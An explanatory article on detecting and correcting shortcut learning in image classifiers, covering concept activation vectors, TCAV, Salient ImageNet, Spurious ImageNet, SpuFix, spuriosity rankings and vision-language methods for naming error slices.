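# Using concepts to find and correct shortcut learning and spurious correlations

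## What is a shortcut, and what can a concept-level explanation show about it?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers by relying on a cue that merely accompanies them in the training data. The clearest examples come from image classifiers, which are neural networks that learn from labelled pictures to sort new ones into classes. A classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them, do well on most photographs of cows, and fail on a cow on a beach. In medical images, the cue may be a ruler beside a mole or a colour cast from one hospital's equipment, and a high test score can lead people to trust a model that has learned little about the disease. One line of research tries to find and remove such cues using concepts, which are properties that a person can recognise and name, such as "ruler" or "grass", and whose traces researchers can look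 for inside the network.

### Correlations in the data, shortcuts in the model

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. Here, "shortcut" means the cue that such a rule depends on. The model relies on this cue because it predicts the label in the training data, but the cue stops predicting the label when conditions change.

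A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between the label and a feature that is not part of what the label means. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish this property of the dataset from a shortcut, which arises only when a model bases its decisions on the correlation. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model ignores, so inspecting the data alone cannot show whether the model uses a shortcut.

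The running example is a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird's shape is a core feature, meaning that it belongs to the object itself. The water or forest in the background is a spurious feature, since it only tends to appear with the object. This division depends on the task. If someone wanted to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be core and the bird spurious. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water), while others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. A spurious feature that comes from data collection is called an artifact, and typical examples are rulers, band-aids and timestamps.

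A network can learn to recognise waterbirds by the background because training rewards correct labels, and nothing ties the label "waterbird" to the bird rather than to the water. Steinmann and colleagues collect several explanations from earlier work for why networks learn the spurious feature. It is often easier to learn, or less noisy, than the core one. Very large networks can also memorise the few training images in which the spurious feature doesn't match the label, which removes the pressure to learn the core feature.

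Researchers often call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions. Hans was responding to the questioners' subtle facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see their faces. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an example when they compared a deep network with an older kind of image classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy, but the older classifier was relying on a source tag that appeared in a corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened sharply, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from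 "car" to "horse".

### How a good score hides a shortcut

Test accuracy did not distinguish those two classifiers because the test pictures carried the same tags as the training pictures. Machine learning researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test images, so correlations in one part also appear in the other. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than random guessing once the positions varied. It had learned to rely on location, which a test on similar data could not have revealed.

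The standard way to expose the problem is to group the images by class label and by whether the spurious feature is present. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on a land background. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can compare two classifiers on 1,000 hypothetical images. One responds only to the background, and the other responds only to the bird and is right nine times in ten.

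| Group | Images | Correct, background only | Correct, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 490 | 490 (100%) | 441 (90%) |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 0 (0%) | 9 (90%) |
| Landbird on water | 10 | 0 (0%) | 9 (90%) |
| Landbird on land | 490 | 490 (100%) | 441 (90%) |
| **Overall accuracy** | 1,000 | **98%** | **90%** |
| **Average group accuracy** | | **50%** | **90%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **0%** | **90%** |

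Overall accuracy counts every image equally, so it depends mostly on the two large groups. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four group accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. Developers normally choose between models using a validation set, a portion of the data held back from training. If they hold back 200 images with the same bias, the groups contain 98, 2, 2 and 98 images, and the background classifier again scores 98%. Developers who choose by overall accuracy would pick this classifier over the one that recognises birds.

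Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran experiments with 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In one task, the network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, while the brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of images. The trained network scored 97.5% on the validation set but 0% on the worst group in that set. On a test set with four equal groups, its accuracy was 51.1%, about chance. Its training accuracy was 100% in every group, even the tiny ones, so it had memorised the exceptions.

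Measuring by group helps only if someone has labelled the spurious feature and the small groups contain enough images. The accuracy of a group with two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In Delzer and Bender's results on tissue slides from two hospitals, average group accuracy was 75.0% on the validation set but 55.3% on the balanced test set. The validation figure was misleadingly high because the model happened to classify both images in one minority group correctly.

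Even so, overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy together remain the usual measure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports both and selects its models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. But worst-group accuracy covers only the groups someone has defined, with the make-up they had when it was measured. When the paper's experiments changed the make-up of the minority group, for instance its mix of bird species, the performance of one competing method dropped by about 34.7%.

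### What an attribution map can and cannot show

Group accuracies can reveal that a model fails without the usual background. They cannot find a cue that nobody has labelled, and for that Lapuschkin and colleagues used an attribution map, a heat map that assigns each part of an input a share of the responsibility for the model's output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the class score (the number the network computes for, say, "horse") and passes it backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its share $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to a total input of $z_j$, it receives

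$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j .$$

The total relevance stays constant from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the class score. For the horse classifier, the relevance was concentrated in the corner with the tag, so a single look at the heatmap was enough to spot the shortcut.

A tag in a corner is easy to identify from an attribution map. Other cases are harder because the map shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties mattered. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker, where the map highlights the black eye and a red stripe on the head. The network might be responding to their colour, their shape or both. Similarly, if a map highlights the water behind a duck, the network might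 be responding to the blue colour, the ripples or the straight horizon.

The difficulty is worse for cues that aren't confined to one part of the image. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, distinguish artifacts that can be outlined, such as band-aids, from ones that can't, such as a slight shift in colour or brightness between two scanners. A brightness shift affects every pixel, including those of the lesion, so a map that highlights the lesion looks reassuring even if brightness drove the decision. A map also explains only one image, so someone has to look through many maps, or cluster them by computer, before concluding anything about a whole class.

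*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people can use attribution maps to tell what a network relies on. The researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was correct. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether a network had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at two kinds of attribution map and rated how important the picture and the caption had each been to the network. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

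Achtibat and colleagues got a less discouraging result with other methods. Their participants judged whether a thick black border had influenced a prediction. With Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, they recognised a real influence in 74.9% of cases but correctly ruled one out in only 52.6%. With the researchers' own method, concept relevance propagation, the figures were 89.1% and 72.6%. This method splits the attribution map by internal unit and shows example images for each unit. Participants knew about the border beforehand, so the study measured how well they could check a suspicion, not how well they would form one.

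### Three places to look for a concept

All concept-level methods split the explanation up by what the network has detected. At any layer, the network turns an image $x$ into a list of $m$ numbers, its activations $a(x)$, which we can treat as a point in $m$-dimensional space. Researchers have looked for concepts there in single units, in directions, and in the features of a learned dictionary.

Single units are the simplest to examine, because one can collect the images for which a unit matters most and see what they share. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Filter 361 helped the network recognise safes by a faint white watermark printed across the pictures. The filter also responded to puma whiskers and spiderweb threads, and several other filters responded to the watermark. Units therefore don't always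 correspond one-to-one with concepts.

A direction is a weighted combination of all the units in a layer, so it can represent a concept that no single unit captures. Finding one requires examples that someone has labeled as having or lacking the concept.

Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary,

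$$a(x) \approx \sum_k s_k(x)\, d_k ,$$

where most of the coefficients $s_k$ are zero and the dictionary has more entries $d_k$ than the layer has units. The hope is that each entry will stand for one thing. Training the autoencoder takes no concept labels, but a person still has to look through the entries to learn which one, if any, means "ruler". Pahde and colleagues make this complaint about older unsupervised methods that factorise the activations, and add that those methods may fail to produce a direction for the artifact in question. Both worries seem to carry over to dictionaries.

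### From example images to a TCAV score

Most of the correction methods build on the direction, which Kim and colleagues introduced as the concept activation vector, or CAV. To find out whether the class "zebra" depends on stripes, a researcher first collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the trained network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The network needs no retraining, and the example pictures need not come from its training data. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tried.

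The next step measures whether movement along this direction changes the answer. If $h_k$ is the class score for class $k$ as a function of the activations, the sensitivity of image $x$ to the concept is the gradient of that score dotted with the CAV:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v .$$

A positive value means that a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for this image. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, summarises a class $X_k$ by the share of its images for which that is so:

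$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|} .$$

A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every image towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes almost every image away, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures and discard concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. The score measures only the direction of each push, not its size, so a concept that pushes every image slightly towards the class gets the same 1.0 as one that dominates the decision.

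In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores reflected what the networks had relied on. For cabs, the score for the picture was high in every network, consistent with their accuracy on uncaptioned images. For cucumbers, the picture's score and the accuracy on uncaptioned images both rose as the captions became less reliable.

The examples for a CAV need extra care when looking for shortcuts. In the table above, 98% of the pictures with water also show a waterbird, so a CAV that separates "water" from "no water" over the whole dataset would largely separate waterbirds from landbirds. Delzer and Bender therefore take both sets of examples from a single class, so that the background is the main difference between them.

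### Why noise misleads the linear classifier

A linear classifier learns weights that separate two sets of examples as cleanly as possible. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that this is the wrong objective for finding the direction of the concept itself.

The best classifier for a concept can have weights that point in a different direction from the concept itself, even in a layer with only two units. Let $t$ be 1 if a picture contains a band-aid and 0 if not, and let $e$ be the brightness of the picture, which varies independently of band-aids. Suppose the first unit has activation $t + e$ and the second has activation $e$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $t$ exactly, so the best classifier has weights in the direction $(1, -1)$. But adding a band-aid to a picture changes only the first unit, so the concept's direction is $(1, 0)$. The $-1$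 in the classifier's weights only cancels the brightness.

The error also makes the sensitivity wrong. If a network's class score is the activation of the second unit, band-aids cannot affect it, but the score's gradient $(0, 1)$ dotted with $(1, -1)$ is $-1$ for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which looks like strong evidence that band-aids count against the class. If the class score is instead the sum of the two units, the dot product is zero even though the score does depend on band-aids.

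The pattern CAV turns the regression round. It asks how each unit's activation varies with the concept label, and takes the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the label:

$$v_{\mathrm{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[a(x),\, t]}{\sigma_t^2} .$$

With labels of 0 and 1, this equals the mean activation of images with the concept minus the mean activation of images without it. In the two-unit layer it gives $(1, 0)$, because brightness is independent of the label and so averages out. If most band-aid photographs were also bright, the pattern CAV would tilt towards brightness too, so the precaution about choosing examples still applies.

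Pahde and colleagues tested pattern CAVs and classifier weights on images of synthetic birds designed so that one body part defined each class, which forced the networks to use it. TCAV scores from pattern CAVs were as far from 0.5 as possible for all three network types, while scores from classifier weights were that far for only one. On X-rays and skin images with inserted artifacts, pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction at every convolutional layer of the network examined, but classifier weights were better at identifying which images contained the artifact. Classifier weights are therefore the sensible choice for finding affected images, and pattern CAVs for measuring or removing the concept's influence.

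### Encoded is not the same as used

A network can encode a concept without using it, and work on shortcuts can go wrong by confusing encoding with use. A concept is encoded if one can recover it from the activations, for instance with a linear classifier that succeeds on new images, and it is used if changing it changes the decision. Kim and colleagues could recover colours accurately throughout the networks they studied, but that does not mean every class depends on colour. Similarly, finding a patient's sex in the activations of a diagnostic network does not prove that the diagnosis depends on it.

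Achtibat and colleagues give an example of a filter that is active but not used for a particular class. They examined four filters that all respond to buttons and keys, and all four are active on a picture of a remote control. Two that represent round buttons count in favour of "remote control", one that represents keyboard layouts counts against it, and filter 446 receives no relevance. Filter 446 matters a great deal for "typewriter keyboard", so whether the model uses a filter has to be checked for each class.

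A network may also use a concept that it doesn't need. When the same researchers switched off, one after another, the 20 filters most responsible for the watermark on a picture of a safe, the network's confidence changed, but it could still recognise the safe from other features. TCAV sensitivity cannot show whether the network needs a concept or only uses it, because it measures the effect of a very small change at one layer. Changing the image itself, as in the Ferrari test, gives more direct evidence of how a shortcut affects the final answer.

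### Find, represent, correct, test again

Pahde and colleagues organise the work as a loop called Reveal2Revise. They first look for a suspicious cue by finding odd attribution maps or odd internal units, which someone who knows the field then inspects. Next they represent the cue, usually with a CAV fitted to the few affected images found so far. To find more affected images, they score each remaining image by $v^\top a(x)$, have a person check the highest-scoring ones, and refit the CAV with the corrected labels.

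They then correct the network, either by projecting the direction out of its activations or by further training that penalises sensitivity to it, and test it again. If the shortcut remains, they repeat the loop. The new test also has to include images without the artifact, because suppressing a spurious feature can damage valid ones. Deleting filter 361 from the ImageNet network would weaken its response to the watermark on safes, but might also make it worse at recognising pumas.

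## Can people sort a network's internal features into core and spurious?

The correction loop of Pahde and colleagues starts when somebody notices an odd unit or attribution map. Singla and Feizi (2021) took a more systematic approach in *Salient ImageNet*. For each class, they picked out the few units that contribute most to the class score and asked paid online workers whether each unit responds to the object or to something else. They then used the labels to test other networks for the same cues.

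### Five units per class

Singla and Feizi began with a robust network, which means one trained on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to make it fail. Earlier work had found that the units of such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. Their network was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional design, and they looked at its penultimate layer, where 2,048 units feed directly into the class scores. If unit $j$ has activation $a_j(x)$ and weight $w_{kj}$ for class $k$, the class score is

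$$h_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j(x) + b_k ,$$

where $b_k$ is a constant. The product $w_{kj}\,a_j(x)$ is therefore what the unit contributes to the score. Singla and Feizi averaged this product over the training images that the network assigned to the class, and kept the five units with the highest averages. An earlier method had selected units by their link to misclassified images, but that would miss a shortcut that gives the right answer every time.

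For each unit, the workers saw the five images that activated it most, a heatmap for each image, and a copy of each image altered to raise the unit's activation further. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers several things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires. The workers also saw a definition of the class and three example photographs. They then said whether the unit's focus was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair of class and unit. The unit counted as spurious for that class if most of them chose "separate object" or "background", and as core otherwise.

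The first round covered 232 ImageNet classes, with five units per class. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious unit. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes. Of the 5,000 pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five units were spurious. Labelling more than five units per class would probably reveal more spurious ones, because in the first round they were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up.

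### Masks and noise

To test other networks, Singla and Feizi turned the heatmaps into soft masks, which give each pixel a value between 0 and 1 according to how strongly it activates the unit. For each pair, they took the 65 images in the class that activated the unit most, about 5% of the class. The workers had judged the unit from only five images, so a second study checked whether the label also fitted the rest. Workers compared the heatmaps of the five images with the highest activations among the 65 and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers said both sets showed the same thing.

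For the larger dataset, Singla and colleagues repeated the check on the top 260 images per pair. Core units passed in 96.5% of cases and spurious units in 86.8%, so the masks are less reliable for spurious features, which the method is meant to expose.

The test itself adds random noise $z$ to the masked region of an image:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m) .$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, usually 0.25, which leaves the content recognisable. If a network does not use a region, noise there should not affect its predictions. For the class "band aid", one of the spurious units responds to fingers. Noise on the fingers lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by 41.5 percentage points on the 65 images, or 27 fewer correct. For "drake", Singla and Feizi found that noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water,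 lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise in any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

The averages are less clear than these striking cases. Four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) criticise the masks for this in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They argue that the noise experiments found no significant difference in classification performance, so it remains unclear whether the cues do any harm.

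The average losses in the first experiment were equal, but this does not mean that the cues have no effect. A network that relied on fingers as much as on band aids would produce the same result. Poor masks could produce it too, and Singla and colleagues found faults in their earlier test. It had tested the two kinds of noise on different sets of images, and the core and spurious masks often overlapped. In the revised version, they used only images with a core mask, enlarged that mask to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside it as spurious.

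The revised test does show a large difference. A ResNet-50 that they trained scored 74.4% on clean images, 52.0% with noise outside the core region (core accuracy) and 12.1% with noise inside it (spurious accuracy). The network depended mostly on the object but still lost 22 points when only the surroundings changed. So the criticism does not hold for the improved masks, except on one point. The object is still in every image, so the test cannot show whether fingers alone would be enough for the network to answer "band aid".

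Comparing networks needs a further step, because some tolerate any kind of noise better than others. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the gap between core accuracy $C$ and spurious accuracy $S$ by the largest gap possible for a network with the same mean $\bar a = (C+S)/2$:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{C - S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)} .$$

This relative core sensitivity is about 0.62 for the ResNet-50 above. Among 42 ready-made models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, averaged 0.23.

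The masks can also guide training. Core risk minimization trains the network on images with noise outside the core mask, so it has to rely on the core region. Combined with a penalty on sensitivity to pixels outside the mask, this raised core accuracy from 52.0% to 63.9% without lowering accuracy on clean images. But the training used the same kind of noise as the core accuracy test, and the penalty alone, which involves no noise, added only about two points. Some of the gain may therefore come from tolerance of noise rather than reduced reliance on the background.

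### Pictures of the cue without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues wanted to know which cues are harmful, by which they mean that the cue triggers the class even when the object is absent. They also started from a robust ResNet-50, but replaced single units with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. For class $k$, they represent each training image by the vector $c(x)$ of its units' contributions $w_{kj}\,a_j(x)$. If $u_l$ is the $l$-th principal component of these vectors, the class score splits exactly into

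$$h_k(x) = \bar h_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1}\cdot u_l)\,\big(u_l \cdot (c(x)-\bar c)\big) ,$$

where the bars denote averages over the class's training images and $\mathbf{1}\cdot u_l$ is the sum of the entries of $u_l$. The number $\alpha_l(x)$ is what component $l$ adds to the score of this image, compared with the class average.

Because components describe how images differ from the average, they can capture a cue that only some of a class's images contain. About 15% of the hummingbird training images clearly show a bird feeder, and one component captured it. Neuhaus and colleagues compared the two methods on the network that Singla and Feizi had used. The top five units for "hummingbird" mostly responded to similar images, and none revealed the feeder.

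People then judged ten components per class. For each component, an algorithm started from a plain grey image and changed it to raise $\alpha_l$. A machine-learning researcher marked the component as spurious if the resulting image mostly showed something other than the class object, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$ all contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mainly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person then removed the doubtful cases, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

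To test them on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of these features and searched nine million pictures for images with a high $\alpha_l$. For each feature, they kept 75 pictures that at least two of four networks had assigned to the class and in which two people agreed that the cue was present and the object absent. They called the resulting dataset Spurious ImageNet. A network's score on it, the AUC, is the probability that a random picture of the object gets a higher class probability than a random picture of the cue without the object. A perfect network scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

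The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630. On "Band Aid" it scored 0.246, so about three times in four it gave a higher "Band Aid" score to a picture without a band aid than to a picture with one. More accurate networks did better. Those trained only on the usual 1,000 classes reached at most 0.882, and the best of those first trained on larger collections reached about 0.92. One likely reason is that some larger collections have separate classes for cues such as flags, so a network can learn that a flag is not a flagpole.

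A network can have a high AUC and still fail, because AUC only compares the two sets of pictures with each other. One network had an AUC of 0.93 on "quill" but still classified more than 70% of the handwriting pictures as quills. Every picture in the dataset had already fooled at least two networks, so the dataset cannot be used to estimate how often networks mistake a bird feeder for a hummingbird in ordinary use.

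### Subtracting the cue from the score

The split of the class score suggests a simple correction, which Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix. It subtracts whatever the spurious components $\mathcal{S}_k$ add to the score:

$$h_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = h_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\} .$$

SpuFix is related to projecting a direction out of the activations, but it requires no retraining and changes only the score of the class for which people judged the component spurious. In the robust ResNet-50, it raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and the AUC for "Band Aid" from 0.246 to 0.778, while accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors were on pictures that did not show the object, such as hockey scenes labelled "puck", which the network had previously classified correctly by relying on the spurious cue.

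To transfer the correction to another network, SpuFix looks for the direction in that network's contributions that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images. The gains in these other networks were usually much smaller. The large convolutional network ConvNeXt-L went from 0.803 to 0.819, and the transformer BEiT-L went from 0.921 to 0.927. The correction hardly changed accuracy, but it leaves most of the problem in place in a strong network.

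These results are also somewhat circular, since the same components were used to select the test pictures and to make the correction. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected 30 more pictures without using any network, ten each for "hummingbird", "gondola" and "flagpole". Before the correction, the robust ResNet-50 assigned 21 of them to the class they were collected for; afterwards, it assigned 7. The sample is small, but it supports the larger result for that network.

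### Ranking a class's own images

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, do without both noise and outside pictures. They object that noise makes images unnatural, that the results depend on its settings, and that some networks have seen noisy images in training. Instead, they sort the photographs of each class by how strongly the spurious units respond. The spuriosity of image $x$ is the average of

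$$\frac{a_j(x) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

over the class's spurious units, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of unit $j$ within the class. For "otter", the top of the ranking shows otters in water and the bottom shows otters on land.

The spurious gap is the difference in accuracy between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each class. All 89 networks did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 points. Part of this gap could arise because unusual photographs are also harder in other ways. But the gaps tended to be large in the same classes across networks (the average correlation between two networks was 0.69), which suggests that the training data matter more than network design.

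Wang and colleagues then retrained only the final layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each affected class. This reduced the gap to less than 5 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random images did not close the gap. The gap narrowed partly because the networks retrained on low-ranked images were less accurate on high-ranked images than those retrained on random images.

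In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning that networks did worse when the spurious cue was prominent. On "car wheel", where the spurious cue is the body of the car, they did 54.2 points worse, presumably because they answered with a type of car. Many of these pictures contain two labelled objects, so the ranking also helps find questionable labels.

Which networks appear to rely most on spurious features depends on the test. In the noise test, transformers trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with captions, had the lowest relative core sensitivity when used without further training. In the ranking test, such CLIP models did unusually well on low-ranked images, given their accuracy on high-ranked ones. Neuhaus and colleagues found no clear difference between transformers and convolutional networks on Spurious ImageNet. Anyone who claims that one kind of network relies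 more on spurious features should therefore say which test they used.

### When the object is hard to see

Fifteen classes had no core units from which to make a core mask. For *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had workers outline the objects by hand in nearly 20,000 photographs of these classes, which include skis, snorkels and hockey pucks. A small transformer choosing among all 1,000 classes still gave the original label more than half the time, whether the researchers greyed out the object or covered it with a neighbouring patch of the picture.

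These objects are often small and off-centre, and the standard cropping of test images sometimes cuts them out completely. When a neighbouring patch covered the objects, a ResNet-50 choosing among the 15 classes identified the original class 67.4% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. Retraining its last layer with both core risk minimization and a balanced set of high- and low-ranked images reduced this only to 63.9%.

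Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied size and position directly. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted the objects back at different sizes, either onto their own background or onto a random one. A standard ResNet-50 gave these results:

| Object's share of the image | Own background, centre | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
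|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

Changing the background caused a drop of 19 points for the largest objects and 30 for the smallest, while position made little difference in this network. The objects were pasted as rectangles, which blend better into their own background than into a random one, so visible edges may have caused part of the drop.

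### Whose judgement decides?

All these datasets depend on people's labels, and some of the labels are doubtful. For the class "groom", Neuhaus and colleagues found four units from the earlier study that responded to almost the same pictures. The workers had labelled three spurious and one core, and three of the four decisions were 3 to 2. For one unit of the class "Alpine ibex", three workers saw a focus on the mountain or background and two saw a focus on the animal, so they disagreed about what the heatmap highlighted even before applying the definitions of core and spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues required two people to agree, which avoids such contradictions but relies on far fewer judges.

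In other cases, the definition of "spurious" is the problem. Water is spurious for a fishing boat, since a boat on a beach is still a fishing boat, but water is reasonable evidence when the boat is hard to see. Singla and colleagues make the same point about matchsticks, where a bright flame can hide the match but also indicates that one is there. None of the workers' three options covered a cue that is useful evidence but not part of the object.

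A unit can also be spurious for one class and core for another. One that responds to mountains is spurious for "ski" but core for "volcano", and Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class. A label therefore applies to a unit only for a particular class. Some units also respond to unrelated things, like the filter that responds to both watermarks and puma whiskers, so a label based on five pictures from one class may not describe the unit's role in other classes.

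Labellers judge only the features that the reference network uses, so they never see a cue that only other networks use. Robust networks seem to rely on context somewhat more than ordinary ones, which helps when looking for spurious cues. The two searches also found different things, as the earlier labelling had found no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet.

Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss a person's sex or race because it relies on heatmaps. Comparing the highest- and lowest-ranked images can help reveal such features. Wang and colleagues placed a new final layer on a robust ImageNet network to classify hair colour in celebrity photographs. The top images for one unit showed people with similar skin colour, and the bottom images showed people with a different skin colour, a link the dataset did not label. The same method found background units for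 Waterbirds without robust training on bird pictures.

Human labelling left nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes without a known spurious cue. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to have a language model propose the cues and an object detector find them. They tested language models that accept images, using Hard ImageNet, the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Choosing the strongest of up to 32 candidate cues for each object exaggerates such gaps somewhat, but a comparison with random rankings indicated that chance alone did not explain them.

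## Can vision-language models name what a classifier gets wrong and why?

The labelling studies started from what a network responds to, but a search for shortcuts can also start from the network's mistakes. A classifier that relies on water will tend to fail on waterbirds in forests, so its errors on waterbirds should have something visible in common. Researchers use the term "error slice" for a set of images that share a property people can describe and on which the model fails unusually often. Vision-language models, which relate images and text, can help find these slices and name what their images share.

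### Words that fit the failures better than the successes

Most of the methods use CLIP or a similar model, which turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, where a picture of a gull is close to the words "a photo of a gull". *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic procedure, which is to embed held-out images in this space, group them so that some groups consist mainly of errors, and look for the phrase whose vector best fits each group. Several later methods also use the phrase to select images and check whether the classifier really does worse on them.

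To see why the comparison with correct predictions matters, suppose a classifier gets 75 of 100 waterbird photographs right and a captioning model describes all 100.

| Word in caption | Among 25 wrong | Among 75 right | Accuracy on images with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 20 (80%) | 60 (80%) | 75% |
| forest | 10 (40%) | 6 (8%) | 37.5% |
| ocean | 1 (4%) | 30 (40%) | 97% |

"Bird" is the most frequent word among the errors, but it is just as frequent among the successes. "Forest" is five times as frequent among the errors as among the successes. The classifier fails on forest backgrounds, so the shortcut is probably the opposite background, water.

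Bias-to-Text, the method that Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) present in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, works much like this. It captions the misclassified images of a class and extracts up to 20 keywords. Instead of counting words in the other captions, it then uses CLIP to compare each keyword $a$ with both sets of images:

$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}) ,$$

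where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the average cosine similarity between the keyword's vector and the images' vectors. On the real Waterbirds data, "forest" scored 2.12 (the reported scores appear to be multiplied by 100), and the classifier was right on 61.5% of the waterbirds with that keyword, compared with about 75% for the whole class. "Species" scored −0.05, with an accuracy of 74.2%. For blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, "man" scored 1.22, and accuracy was 38.2% compared with 86.0% for the class.

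### Different ways to group the errors

Bias-to-Text only separates right from wrong within a class. Domino tries to find several groups at once by fitting a mixture model, which treats each image as a draw from one of a number of hidden slices $S_j$. The fit maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma} ,$$

where $z_i$ is the image's CLIP vector, $y_i$ its label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. A large $\gamma$ favours slices with one kind of error, and a small $\gamma$ favours slices whose images look alike. To name a slice, Domino subtracts the average vector of the class from the average vector of the slice and picks the closest of several thousand phrases.

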